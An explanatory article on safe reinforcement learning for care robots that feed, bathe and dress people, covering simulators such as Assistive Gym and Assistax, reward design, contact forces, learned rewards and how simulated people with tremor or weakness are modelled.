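# Safe reinforcement learning for robots that feed, dress and wash people

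## What care robots do and how reinforcement learning trains them

Care robots help people with the activities of daily living, which are basic self-care tasks such as eating, dressing and washing. Some of them do this through physical contact, such as lifting a spoon to a person's mouth, pulling a sleeve over an elbow or drawing a washcloth along a forearm. Engineers can program such a movement by hand for one body in one posture, but the program may fail when the next person sits lower, trembles or turns away. In reinforcement learning, a computer program instead tries actions, receives a score for their results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of reinforcement learning that tries to keep people from harm, both while the program is still learning and making mistakes and later, when the finished robot is in use.

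People who need help eating, dressing or washing include older adults whose strength or memory is failing and younger people with paralysis, tremor or weak muscles. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a free simulator for care robots, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 85 million people in the United States (27.2 percent) had a disability in 2014, and about 55 million had a severe one. Those figures cover every kind of disability, so the number of people who need help eating or washing is smaller.

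Much of the technology sold or studied as "care robotics" never touches anyone. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into five kinds. Socially assistive robots keep people company and prompt them to exercise or take medicine. Teleoperated robots let a nurse check on people remotely by video. Service robots carry supplies and disinfect rooms. Ambient systems use cameras, radar and pressure mats to monitor for danger. Assistive robots give hands-on help with eating and hygiene, and this group also includes smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons.

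### Care robots in homes in 2026

Judging by the public evidence, the robots that have reached homes do little hands-on care. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News at the end of May, describes one of them, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it in the apartment of a 59-year-old man with dementia and his wife, who uses a motorized wheelchair. Several times a day, it asks him whether he wants to exercise and plays a workout video on its screen, or reminds him to eat lunch or drink water.

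The same Los Angeles Times story, *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, lists the rest of the robot's duties: medicine reminders, evening-routine reminders, and prompts to wash himself, which start only once he has entered the bathroom. His wife credits the robot with saving her hours of work a day, which it does through well-timed reminders and prompts. The standard model also has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. This is closer to physical care, but the story describes it as something the model can do, not as one of the robot's jobs in this household.

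Hello Robot released Stretch 4 in May 2026 at $29,950 for researchers, developers and application engineers. Fox News' *A wheeled robot may beat humanoids into your home* says the technical sheet lists research, development and laboratory use as the robot's current purpose, with home pilots planned. Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* page invites "a small number of individuals" to take part in home use, with engineers and an occupational therapist delivering the robot.

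Machines built for a single physical task are further along, at least as products. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a portable feeding unit, a capsule-shaped shower chair for bedridden patients and a sliding transfer system for tight rooms, all shown at a showcase in Seoul in September 2026. Their appearance there is little evidence of how many people eat or wash with them at home.

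Homes are also difficult places for robots to work because, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out, they have clutter, shifting light, pets, narrow passages and furniture that moves from week to week. Staff in a care home can reset a stalled machine, but private homes often have long gaps between visits, so a robot that stops with a full spoon in the air may have nobody nearby to reset it.

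### One spoonful as a learning problem

Suppose a woman sits in a wheelchair and a robot arm holds a spoonful of yogurt half a metre from her mouth. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the angle and speed of each robot joint, the position of her head, whether her lips are open and where the yogurt sits on the spoon. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the robot through its sensors, such as its own joint angles, the force on the spoon and a camera's estimate of where her head is. An *action* is the command for the next instant, for example a small change in the angle of each joint. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action. It might be small and positive for bringing the spoon closer, large and positive when food enters her mouth, and negative when food falls on her lap.

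An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the starting position until the robot succeeds or time runs out. In Assistive Gym, an episode lasts 200 steps at ten steps a second, so the robot has 20 seconds per spoonful. Training adjusts the robot's *policy*, the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network.

Training looks for the policy, written $\pi$, with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

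$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, food that arrives ten seconds from now is worth about 37 percent as much as food that arrives at once. If the reward counts only delivered food, a fast thrust therefore scores higher than a slow approach, so designers have to specify gentleness explicitly.

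The robot never sees the whole state. The spoon hides part of the mouth from the camera, no sensor detects a sore tooth, and a person about to cough can look just like a person about to bite. Two situations that produce the same observation may call for opposite actions. Researchers call this problem partial observability, and a task that has it is a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how the policy in such a task acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything the robot has sensed and done so far. If the force on the spoon has risen for three consecutive readings, the belief should assign more probability to the spoon being against the person's teeth, even though a single reading would not be enough to tell. In practice, engineers often replace the full distribution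 with a short list of features computed from the camera image and the joint sensors.

Erickson and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. During training, the policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, so that the robot tries variations. After a batch of episodes, PPO compares each action's outcome with the usual outcome from that point. It then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Because a batch is a noisy sample, a large change based on a few lucky episodes can ruin a policy that partly works. PPO therefore removes the incentive to shift any action's probability beyond a set margin in one update, then gathers a fresh batch. In Assistive Gym, 36 copies of the scene each ran one episode in parallel, so every update used 7,200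 steps. A full training run took 10 million steps, which is 50,000 episodes and roughly 1,400 updates. Keeping updates small protects the learning process but not the person, since even a slight change to the policy can make the robot jab them hard.

The arm itself makes the search large. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot or a body can move. A spoon in the air has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. Many robot arms have seven joints, one more than they need to place the spoon, and the spare joint lets the elbow swing while the spoon stays still. This helps the arm reach around a wheelchair, but it also means the elbow's position can't be worked out from the spoon's position and orientation alone.

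Engineers call a problem high-dimensional when describing a state or an action takes many numbers. Each added number multiplies the possible combinations. If each of an arm's seven joints could only turn one way, turn the other way or hold still, the arm would have 2,187 possible actions at every step. A robot with two such arms would have almost 4.8 million, and real joints can turn by any amount. The person's body adds more dimensions, and the model human in Assistive Gym has 40 controllable joints. No program can try every combination, so a policy has to generalize from the situations in its training, which will always leave out some bodies and postures.

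### Contact as the task

A familiar way to make a robot safe is to keep it away from people. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, describe a caregiving system with a set of hard rules that the robot must never break, among them that it must not collide with a person and must keep a minimum distance. They write such a distance rule as

$$h(x) = \mathrm{dist}(\text{robot}, \text{human}) - d_{\min}$$

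where $x$ is the current state and the situation counts as safe as long as $h(x)$ is zero or more. One of their illustrations sets the distance at 30 centimetres. For a robot that carries a knife this is sensible. For a robot that carries a spoon it means that dinner stops 30 centimetres from the lips.

The central difficulty is that a rule keeping robots at a distance from people treats contact as failure, but feeding, dressing and washing require contact. Wu and colleagues tailor their constraints to the task. They observe that earlier methods for fitting robots to their surroundings typically either left people out or fixed a safety distance in advance, which they judge insufficient for care. Reducing that distance to zero would not fix the rule, because a light touch on the lip and a blow to the teeth both happen at zero distance.

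*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as contact-rich when success requires sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. The definition includes massaging a person but excludes avoiding obstacles, which a robot can do without touching anything. Washing an arm and pulling a sleeve along it both fit easily. Feeding is a borderline case because the spoon meets the mouth only briefly, but it also requires contact in which motion and force depend on each other.

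When a robot has to touch a person, safety depends on the force it applies. Zhang and colleagues describe limits on how large a force can get, how quickly it can rise and how much can build up over time, with separate limits for fragile regions. These limits are harder to keep than a set distance. A spoon that moves five millimetres too far does no damage in free air, but if a tooth blocks it, the motors keep pushing towards a position the spoon cannot reach, and this creates force. The physics also changes abruptly on contact, and again when a sticking surface starts to slide, so a safety proof that holds for the approach may not hold for the contact. Engineers can address the problem during learning, by constraining training to keep expected harm under a set limit, and during use, with run-time filters that check each action before the motors carry it out.

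### Why training starts in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns that an action is bad by taking it. Early in training its actions are close to random, and some of the people who most need a feeding robot cannot pull their heads back or push its arm away. Training for 50,000 episodes of 20 seconds each would take about 278 hours of uninterrupted spoon-feeding. Erickson and colleagues also ran each training three times and kept the best result, which brings the total to more than 800 hours. No patient could sit through that, and an ethics committee should not allow the attempt.

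Robots that learn from human demonstrations would avoid the random thrusts of trial and error, but demonstration data is scarce. Wu and colleagues note that RT-1, a general-purpose robot system, needed about 130,000 demonstrations, which took 17 months to collect. They add that the people who most need assistance are the least represented in existing datasets, and that collecting more data is risky because feeding and dressing involve continuous interaction with a person.

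Training starts with a simulated arm, spoon and person, so a blow to the face lowers the robot's reward but hurts no one. Simulation is also fast. On one 36-processor cloud machine, training in Assistive Gym took between 2 and 19 hours for most tasks, but about six days for dressing, which involves moving cloth.

The price is the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance or safety when a policy from simulation meets real bodies, cloth, food and sensors. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the cause from the effect. They keep the term "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two worlds, in how things move and in what sensors report, and they call the resulting change in a policy's score the performance gap:

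$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Several sources of the mismatch bear directly on care. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, but lips and forearms are soft. To save computing time, simulators also reduce contact to single points or to simple springs and dampers. Simulated people usually follow preset motions with a few basic reactions, while real people's behavior depends on context and sometimes makes no sense. A policy can learn to exploit any of these errors during training. If the simulated woman never coughs or turns her head late, a fast approach never goes wrong, and PPO will make fast approaches more likely.

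Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy trained in an imperfect simulator can still work in the real world if it tolerates the differences between the two, and much of the engineering is meant to build that tolerance. Their measure of the performance gap compares only reward, so care robots need to be evaluated with another measure as well. A robot might deliver as many spoonfuls to real people as it did in simulation but press twice as hard on their lips. If the reward didn't count force, the performance gap would be zero.

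## Choosing what the robot senses, does and is rewarded for

A simulator provides the bodies and the physics. Before a robot can learn in it, designers must also decide which numbers the policy receives, which commands it can send and how to score each result. Assistive Gym is a good example because its developers published the set-up in 2019 and later groups still compare their own simulators with it.

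### Six tasks and four robots

Erickson and colleagues built Assistive Gym on PyBullet, a free physics engine. Assistive Gym has the same programming interface as OpenAI Gym, a widely used set of practice problems for reinforcement learning, so researchers can try a new algorithm without rebuilding the scene.

In the feeding task, the robot carries small spheres, which stand for food, to the person's mouth on a spoon. Drinking is similar, except that the robot tilts a cup. In itch scratching, the robot must scratch a random spot on the person's right arm with a small tool. In bathing, the person lies in bed in a random posture while the robot wipes the right arm with a washcloth tool. In dressing, the robot pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm. The sixth task, arm manipulation, starts with the person's right arm hanging off the bed, and the robot must lift it back beside the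 torso with a scoop.

Four commercial robots attempt these tasks: the two-armed PR2 and Baxter, and the single-armed Sawyer and Jaco. A badly placed robot can fail even with a well-trained policy, so the software first tries 100 random base positions and keeps the one from which the arm can reach the most goals without a collision. In the wheelchair tasks, the Jaco arm instead sits at a fixed point on the chair. The software also shifts the tool's starting position by up to five centimetres along each axis, which stops the policy from memorizing a single movement.

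Each robot needed a separate policy for each task, making 24 policies, and each policy was trained three times, for a total of 72 runs. Scratching trained fastest, in 2 hours, and drinking took 19 hours. Dressing took about six days because the gown's cloth slowed the simulation. A run of 10 million steps amounts to about 11.6 days of simulated care, so dressing ran only twice as fast as real time.

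Shorter training is enough for some tasks. In *Improving Assistive Robotics with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jakhotiya and Haque (2022) repeated three of the tasks with a tenth of the training steps, which took 7 to 10 hours per run on a desktop processor. Their feeding policy earned an average reward of 114, compared with 108 in the original study. The rewards for bathing (51, compared with 109) and scratching (46, compared with 281) were much lower. The bathing reward had stopped rising after about 400,000 steps, so a flat learning curve did not mean that the robot had learned the task as well as it could.

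### What the robot senses

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) lists the inputs for two Assistive Gym tasks, feeding and itch scratching. In feeding, the basic sensor readings are 25 numbers: the spoon's position (3) and orientation (4), the offset between spoon and mouth (3), the robot's joint angles (7), the head's position (3) and orientation (4), and the force of the spoon on the person (1). For bathing, Erickson and colleagues describe the tool's position and orientation (7 numbers), the joint angles (7), the positions of the shoulder, elbow and wrist (9) and the force on the tool, which makes 24 numbers if the force counts as one.

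None of the 25 numbers given to Tien and colleagues' feeding policy describes the food, so the policy cannot detect whether the yogurt is still on the spoon. It still succeeded in 99 percent of simulated trials, because the simulator tracks the food and includes it in the reward. Movements that spill food earn less reward, so training makes them rarer, and the robot learns to carry the spoon level without sensing spills. On a real robot, the same policy would bring an empty spoon to someone's mouth just as it would a full one.

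Erickson and colleagues tried to give the simulated robot only information that a real one could measure. They point to software that finds a person's joints in a photograph, and to pressure mats that locate a body on a bed. In the simulator, however, the positions are exact. A small test in *RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a more detailed care simulator, shows why this matters. They trained a policy to wipe an arm and then ran it on a real robot, with printed markers on one volunteer's shoulder and elbow so that a camera could find them. Four of five trials succeeded, but the count excluded failures in which the camera misread the markers. The result therefore reflects how well the robot moved, and gives little evidence of how often the whole system would work.

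Designers could instead feed camera images straight into the policy. But a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains about 49,000 numbers, and the robot would have to learn to find the arm as well as wipe it. The simulator would also have to render an image at every step. Training on body positions takes much less computation, but the robot then needs a separate vision system to estimate them. The policy will have no practice with that system's errors unless designers add similar ones during training.

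Designers must also choose whether the policy should remember earlier readings. Assistive Gym's standard policy, a small network with two layers of 64 units, acts on the current reading alone. Memory has not helped much so far, although it should help with partial observability. Jakhotiya and Haque gave the policy a memory network, and its reward stayed negative on all three tasks. They suspect that the network could not represent such precise arm movements, or that its stored memories went out of date during training. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) also found that memory brought no improvement in *Assistax*, a faster simulator modelled on Assistive Gym and since revised, and that it made one version of PPO worse. In both simulators the policy receives exact body positions, so memory has less missing information to recover than it would with a real camera.

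### What the robot does

An action in Assistive Gym is a set of seven numbers, each the change in angle of one joint in the robot's arm. A robot that uses both arms needs 14. If the simulated person also learns to move, the person's action has 4 numbers for the head or 10 for the arm. Together, the robot and person then make 11 joint changes at every step in feeding and 17 in bathing.

Assistax uses torques, or turning forces, instead. The policy sets how hard each motor twists, and the simulated physics determines where the arm goes. The simulated person is also simpler, with two controllable joints for the head or three for the arm, so each action consists of 9 numbers for feeding and 10 for bathing.

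This choice affects what happens when the robot meets resistance. With angle commands, a lower-level controller drives the joints towards the requested position, and many such controllers behave roughly like a spring:

$$F \approx k\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between where the spoon is and where the command would put it, and $k$ is the stiffness. If $k$ were 2,000 newtons per metre, a spoon blocked five millimetres short of its target would press with 10 newtons, and one blocked two centimetres short would press with 40. Erickson and colleagues limited the strength of each motor to make policies that use a lot of force less likely.

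With torque commands, the force depends less directly on where the person is. When the arm is still and touching something, the torques beyond those that hold up its own weight satisfy

$$\tau = J^{\top} F$$

where $F$ is the force at the spoon and $J$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that depends on the arm's posture. For most postures, small extra torques mean a light push, even if the face is closer than the robot estimated. The drawback is that the policy has to steer the whole arm by balancing seven torques, and an error makes the arm accelerate instead of stopping slightly off target. Assistive Gym and Assistax also differ in their bodies and rewards, so their scores can't settle which kind of command is gentler.

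### The reward for feeding

Tien and colleagues write out the feeding reward as a sum of four terms:

$$R = w_d\,r_{\text{distance}} + w_a\,r_{\text{action}} + w_f\,r_{\text{food}} + r_{\text{pref}}$$

The weights $w$ set how much each of the first three terms counts. The distance term is

$$r_{\text{distance}} = -\lVert p_{\text{mouth}} - p_{\text{spoon}} \rVert$$

so the robot loses a little at every step for being away from the mouth. Designers include a term like this because a robot that moves at random almost never delivers food, and a reward for delivery alone would be zero nearly every time. The distance term gives the algorithm something to improve from the first episode.

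The action term, $r_{\text{action}} = -\lVert a \rVert$, subtracts the size of the seven joint changes. The food term depends on how many pieces have entered the mouth and how many have fallen on the floor. The last term, $r_{\text{pref}}$, penalizes rough or messy treatment of the person, such as applying force, moving fast or dropping food on the body.

Without the preference penalties, the robot is likely to rush unless rushing spills the food. Suppose the spoon starts half a metre away and approaches at a steady speed. If it takes 5 seconds, the distances over 50 steps add up to about 12.5 metres. If it takes 15 seconds, they add up to about 37.5 metres, so the slower approach incurs three times the distance penalty. The action term penalizes detours and jitter but doesn't discourage haste, because the joint changes add up to the length of the arm's path, which is the same at either speed.

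A policy trained with this reward is a starting point. *PrefCLM* (2024), which builds rewards with the help of large language models, used such a policy to prepare a robot for a user study. It describes the result as "basic functionality", meaning bringing the spoon to within a certain distance of the user's mouth.

### What counts as success

The reward guides training, but its size is hard to interpret. Average rewards of 281 for scratching and 108 for feeding mostly reflect how the designers set the weights. Assistive Gym therefore also has a pass mark for each task. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) lists four of them. Feeding succeeds if at least 75 percent of the food enters the person's mouth, and drinking succeeds if at least 75 percent of the water does. Scratching requires at least 25 scratching motions near the itch. For bathing, the simulator places markers three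 centimetres apart around the arm, and the robot must wipe off at least 30 percent of them.

These are low standards for care. A robot can drop a quarter of every spoonful on someone's lap, or leave more than two thirds of the arm unwashed, and still pass. The thresholds for feeding, drinking and bathing also contain no force limit, so a robot can pass even if its spoon hits the person's teeth. Scratching is a partial exception because, according to Tien and colleagues, a scratch counts only if the tool has moved a minimum distance since the last contact and presses no harder than a set maximum. But a hard jab is only left out of the count, so a robot that makes 25 gentle scratches and one hard jab would still pass.

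The thresholds also leave out how the person feels about the robot. To study this, Erickson, Gu and Kemp put eight able-bodied volunteers in virtual reality headsets and let simulated robots feed, wash and scratch them. The volunteers tried both the original policies and revised ones trained with more varied bodies, and rated each robot's performance, safety, comfort and speed. The two sets of policies had similar rewards and success rates in the ordinary simulator, but the volunteers disagreed that the original policies had succeeded and agreed that the revised ones had.

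### How a reward goes wrong

The arm manipulation task shows what can happen when parts of a reward conflict. The robot earns reward for moving its scoop towards the person's arm and for lifting the arm towards the torso. These task rewards are the same whichever part of the scoop touches the skin. Erickson and colleagues found that the trained robots often lifted the arm with the scoop's thin edge.

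Pressure is force divided by area. If the robot supports 30 newtons of an arm's weight on 60 square centimetres of flat scoop, the pressure is 5,000 pascals. If the same weight rests on two square centimetres of the scoop's edge, the pressure is 150,000 pascals, thirty times as much.

The results don't suggest that the robots found a loophole in the reward, because it already penalized high pressure and they incurred that penalty heavily. All four had a negative average reward on this task, and the best succeeded in only 8 percent of trials. Erickson and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's difficulty in learning to lift the arm while also respecting the person's preferences. PPO's small updates may have contributed, since a policy has to turn the tool to go from the edge to the flat side, and a half-turned scoop might drop the arm and score worse than either position. The sensors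 were also not much help, because they measured the force on the tool but not the area of contact.

Assistax has a similar task, in which the robot lifts a weak arm with a hook. Hinckeldey and colleagues address the problem more directly by adding a reward term for how well the hook lines up with the wrist and giving the policy the angle between the two. This is sensible, but the alignment term has a scale factor of 0.1, while the term for bringing the arm to the waist has a factor of 10, so a robot that lifts the arm at a bad angle would still get most of the reward. The alignment term also measures the tool's angle, which is only a rough substitute for the pressure on the skin.

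Designers can also avoid writing the reward by hand and have a program learn it from comparisons. Someone looks at two attempts, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward function $r$ so that

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of the two attempts. The larger the gap between the totals, the more certain the predicted choice. Tien and colleagues tested this on feeding with 52,326 comparisons. They took the answers from Assistive Gym's own reward, which let them check the learned reward against a known truth.

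The learned reward ranked the better attempt higher in 97.6 percent of new pairs. But a robot trained on it succeeded in 60 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot sometimes moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head.

The cause was a missing absolute value. Let $y$ be the spoon's position along the line from the robot to the mouth, with $y = 0$ at the mouth and negative values in front of it. The correct reward rises as $|y|$ shrinks. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon was in front of the face, where shrinking $|y|$ is the same as increasing $y$, so the program learned to reward an increase in $y$. Once the spoon passed the mouth, the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved farther away, and the robot kept going. This robot scored 277 under the learned reward and −27 under the true one, while the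 competent robot scored 124 and 129.

In a separate comparison, Tien and colleagues left the food out of the learned reward's inputs, and success fell to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy can succeed without sensing the food if the reward takes it into account, but here both lacked information about it. In the scratching task, the learned reward led to success in about 1 percent of trials. Performance rose sharply after the researchers added an explicit signal for a completed scratch. High accuracy on recorded examples is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on, because training pushes the robot into situations that the examples never covered.

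### Speed or realism

Designers usually discover faults like these by training a robot, watching it and changing the reward, so the time each run takes limits how many versions they can try. Assistax is mainly an attempt to cut that time. Its five tasks are scratching, bathing, feeding, arm lifting and tooth brushing. Running 1,024 copies of the bathing scene on one graphics processor, it simulated about 39,900 steps a second. Assistive Gym simulated 97 with a single copy on an ordinary processor, which made Assistax 412 times faster for bathing. It was 139 times faster for scratching and 228 times faster for feeding.

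The comparison overstates Assistax's advantage, since Assistive Gym can also run many copies at once. Hinckeldey and colleagues estimate that a complete training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes in Assistax and 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym, which makes Assistax about 25 times faster. They call even this figure indicative because the two systems differ in more than simulation speed. The gain is still large enough that a team could test twenty versions of a feeding reward in under seven hours.

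Assistax runs fast partly because its simulation is simplified. Its physics engine slows down sharply as the number of collisions grows, so the developers built the robot and furniture from simple rigid shapes such as capsules and boxes, and switched off collision checks between parts that are unlikely to meet. Assistax also has no cloth and no dressing task. Hinckeldey and colleagues accept that soft bodies would suit care better, but they built Assistax mainly for researchers who study how separately trained policies work together.

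The simplification also changes the reward. The feeding score has no term for food at all. It depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, its tilt, its approach speed and its contact force, with the tilt standing in for spilling. The force term is

$$r_f = \frac{f}{f^*}\,e^{-f/f^*}$$

where $f$ is the force on the person and $f^*$ is the target, 1 newton. The term is zero without contact and highest at exactly 1 newton. At 2 newtons the robot still gets 74 percent of the maximum, and at 5 newtons about 9 percent. This is a neat way to reward a light touch, which a plain penalty on force would discourage. But the term never becomes negative. A shove of 50 newtons earns practically nothing, the same as not touching the person, so this term alone gives the robot no reason to treat a hard blow as worse than a miss.

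RCareWorld, by contrast, can simulate muscles, soft tissue, cloth and fluids in homes with assistive equipment. Ye and colleagues built it with occupational therapists, caregivers and people who receive care. They measured how much the muscles and soft tissue slow the simulation by moving one simulated person's neck in an empty scene. The simulation ran at 507 frames a second with a plain skeleton, 447 with muscles added, and 87 with soft tissue added instead. Muscles therefore slow the simulation only slightly, while soft tissue, which matters more when a robot presses on someone, makes it almost six times slower.

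RCareWorld simulates more realistic bodies, but some of its tasks include little of the care they are named after. Its "toileting" task consists of lifting a toilet lid, and "ambulating" means opening a door. Its feeding task ends with the spoon near the mouth, so the robot doesn't have to put any food in. The feeding reward at each step is 0 if the food has fallen, 1 if it is still on the spoon and 2 if the spoon is also near the mouth. A robot that holds a full spoon and never moves therefore gets half the maximum reward, although the trained policy did reach the mouth in 92 percent of trials.

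The bathing reward subtracts both the distance to the elbow and the force on the sponge. Read literally, the formula lowers the reward as much for one newton of force as for one metre of distance. The scaling between the two determines whether the robot presses firmly enough to clean anything. The success test requires only that the robot reach the elbow without exceeding a force limit, so a robot that presses too lightly to clean can still pass.

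| | Assistive Gym (2019) | RCareWorld (2022) | Assistax (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Feeding, drinking, bathing, dressing, scratching, arm manipulation | Feeding, bathing, dressing, limb repositioning, opening doors, lifting a toilet lid | Feeding, bathing, tooth brushing, scratching, arm lifting |
| Robot commands | Changes in joint angles | Joint positions, speeds or torques | Joint torques |
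| Person's body | Rigid | Rigid, with muscles or with soft tissue | Rigid, simple shapes |
| Cloth | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the feeding reward tracks | Food in the mouth, spills, distance and rough treatment | Food on the spoon and nearness to the mouth | Spoon distance, tilt, speed and force |
| Reported speed | 97 to 228 steps a second, one copy | 87 to 507 frames a second, one person in an empty scene | About 32,000 to 40,000 steps a second, 1,024 copies |

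The speeds in the last row come from different machines and scenes, so they give only a rough idea of scale. For feeding, a team could work out the reward in Assistax and then retrain in a simulator that has food and softer skin. The team would have to recheck the reward's force terms, because the same movement produces different forces on a rigid face than on a soft one. This approach wouldn't work for dressing, because the robot needs simulated cloth from the first training episode.

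## Simulating the person who receives care

A robot trained in simulation learns about people only from the simulated person, so mistakes in that person's body or behaviour carry over into the policy. Designers usually start with a skeleton that has plausible proportions and joint limits, then add impairments such as tremor and decide how the person behaves while the robot works. Since 2026, some groups have also measured how real bodies and manikins respond to contact and adjusted their simulations to match.

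### The body and its joint limits

Assistive Gym comes with one male and one female body. Erickson and colleagues took their sizes, weights and joint limits from published 50th-percentile values for adults. Each body has 40 joints across the head, torso, arms, waist and legs, and its limbs can collide with one another. The software builds each body from a list of numbers, so it is easy to change, but every robot in the 2019 experiments trained on only these two bodies.

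The simplest way to limit a simulated joint is to give it a fixed minimum and maximum angle, but a real joint's range depends on the positions of other joints. An elbow folds much further when the upper arm hangs beside the torso than when it is pulled behind the back. If the simulated limits are too loose, the robot may learn to push an arm into a position that would injure someone, and if they are too strict, it may miss useful ways to help.

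Jiang and Liu (2017), in *Data-Driven Approach to Simulating Realistic Human Joint Constraints*, trained a neural network to represent these dependencies. They built on work by Akhter and Black, who had recorded trained athletes in a wide variety of stretching poses and written a procedure that labels any pose as possible or impossible. A physics engine can't use such a label to work out which way to push an arm that has gone too far. Jiang and Liu generated about 400,000 random poses, labelled them with the procedure and trained the network to reproduce the labels. For an arm, the network takes three shoulder angles and one elbow angle, written $q$, and outputs a number $C(q)$ between −0.5 and 0.5, where $C(q) \geq 0$ means the pose counts as possible.

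Because the network is smooth, the engine can calculate how $C$ changes with each joint angle. When the arm reaches the boundary, the engine applies the joint torques

$$\tau = \left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial q}\right)^{\top} f, \qquad f \geq 0$$

which push the arm back towards possible poses, with $f$ just large enough to stop it crossing. In tests, the simulated elbow could bend to 180 degrees with the upper arm beside the torso, but only to 35 degrees with the upper arm behind it.

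Assistive Gym uses the same network more crudely. At every step it checks both arms, and if the network classifies an arm's pose as impossible, it returns that arm to its position one step earlier. This gives the robot no warning as the arm nears its limit, whereas a real shoulder tightens and starts to hurt before it stops moving. None of the reward's penalties for rough treatment covers joint strain, so a robot can hold an arm at the very end of its range without being directly penalized.

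The network agrees with the labels on 95 percent of new random poses, but this only measures how well it copies a procedure based on athletes. Many people who need help with dressing have stiffer shoulders than an athlete. A robot trained with these limits could learn to try to raise an older man's arm further than his shoulder allows.

Someone also has to pose the simulated body for each task, place it in the scene and decide where the robot should touch it. *GenPHRI* (2026) automates this work by generating a suitable simulated person, a compatible placement and a contact path from a written description of the care task. It does not need demonstrations of the task.

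### Tremor, weakness and limited movement

Assistive Gym models three impairments and gives each simulated person one of them at random. For tremor, it adds an offset to the joint angles of the arm or head:

$$q_t = \bar{q} + \varepsilon\,(-1)^{t \bmod 2}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim U(0, 20^\circ)$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the angle the person is trying to hold. The simulator draws $\varepsilon$ uniformly from 0 to 20 degrees once, when it creates the person. The sign of the offset flips at every step.

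Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 20 degrees and the person is trying to hold an elbow at 90 degrees. The target angle is 110 degrees at one step, 70 at the next and 110 again at the one after. A full cycle takes two steps, and the simulator runs at ten steps a second, so the frequency is

$$f = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.1\ \text{s}} = 5\ \text{Hz}$$

This frequency is plausible, since the resting tremor of Parkinson's disease is usually about 4 to 6 Hz. But the simulated frequency depends entirely on how many steps the simulator runs per second. At 20 steps per second, the same formula would produce a 10 Hz tremor.

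The size of the movement is much less plausible. If the forearm measures 25 centimetres from elbow to wrist, a 40-degree swing moves the wrist about 17 centimetres, and it has to return a tenth of a second later. Weak joints may not keep up with this target, and an average draw of 10 degrees halves the distance, but the tremor is still violent. It is also too regular. Real tremors grow and fade, and many change when the person reaches for something or relaxes. Because the robot also acts ten times a second, it always measures the limb near one end of the swing or the other.

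For weakness, the simulator multiplies the maximum torque of each joint by a factor $\beta$ between 0.25 and 1. For a limited range of motion, it multiplies the joint's fixed limits by a factor $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1:

$$\tau_{\max}' = \beta\,\tau_{\max}, \qquad [\,l_{\min}',\ l_{\max}'\,] = [\,\gamma\,l_{\min},\ \gamma\,l_{\max}\,]$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a joint that normally turns from −60 to 120 degrees can turn only from −30 to 60. The lower limit is always negative and the upper one always positive, so the joint can still reach zero, its neutral position. Many stiff joints cannot reach that position. For example, a person's elbow may stay bent after a stroke, which no value of $\gamma$ reproduces. The factor also does not change the network of athletes' joint limits.

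Each simulated person has only one impairment, so none has both a tremor and stiff joints, although many people with Parkinson's disease do. The formulas expose the robot to more variety than a single healthy body would, but they are a weak basis for claims about how it would treat people with a particular condition.

### A person who holds still and a person who helps

In Assistive Gym's basic experiments, the simulated person tries to hold one pose for the whole episode. This is unrealistic for many people, who can lean towards a spoon or turn an arm so that a washcloth reaches the underside. Erickson and colleagues therefore repeated five of the six tasks with a simulated person who learns to move, training that person's policy and the robot's together on a shared reward. This method, called co-optimization, comes from *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*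 (Clegg and colleagues, 2019), which also describes a model of human behaviour that adapts to different physical abilities.

The person's policy and the robot's policy are separate neural networks, and PPO trains both at the same time. Each policy receives the joint angles of the body it controls. The person has just enough strength to lift the arm or head against gravity. Erickson and colleagues then ran 100 trials per task and reported the success rate of the robot with the highest average reward.

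| Task | Person holds still | Person learns to help | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 54% | 68% | 14 |
| Bathing | 24% | 81% | 57 |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% | 11 |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% | 7 |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% | 63 |
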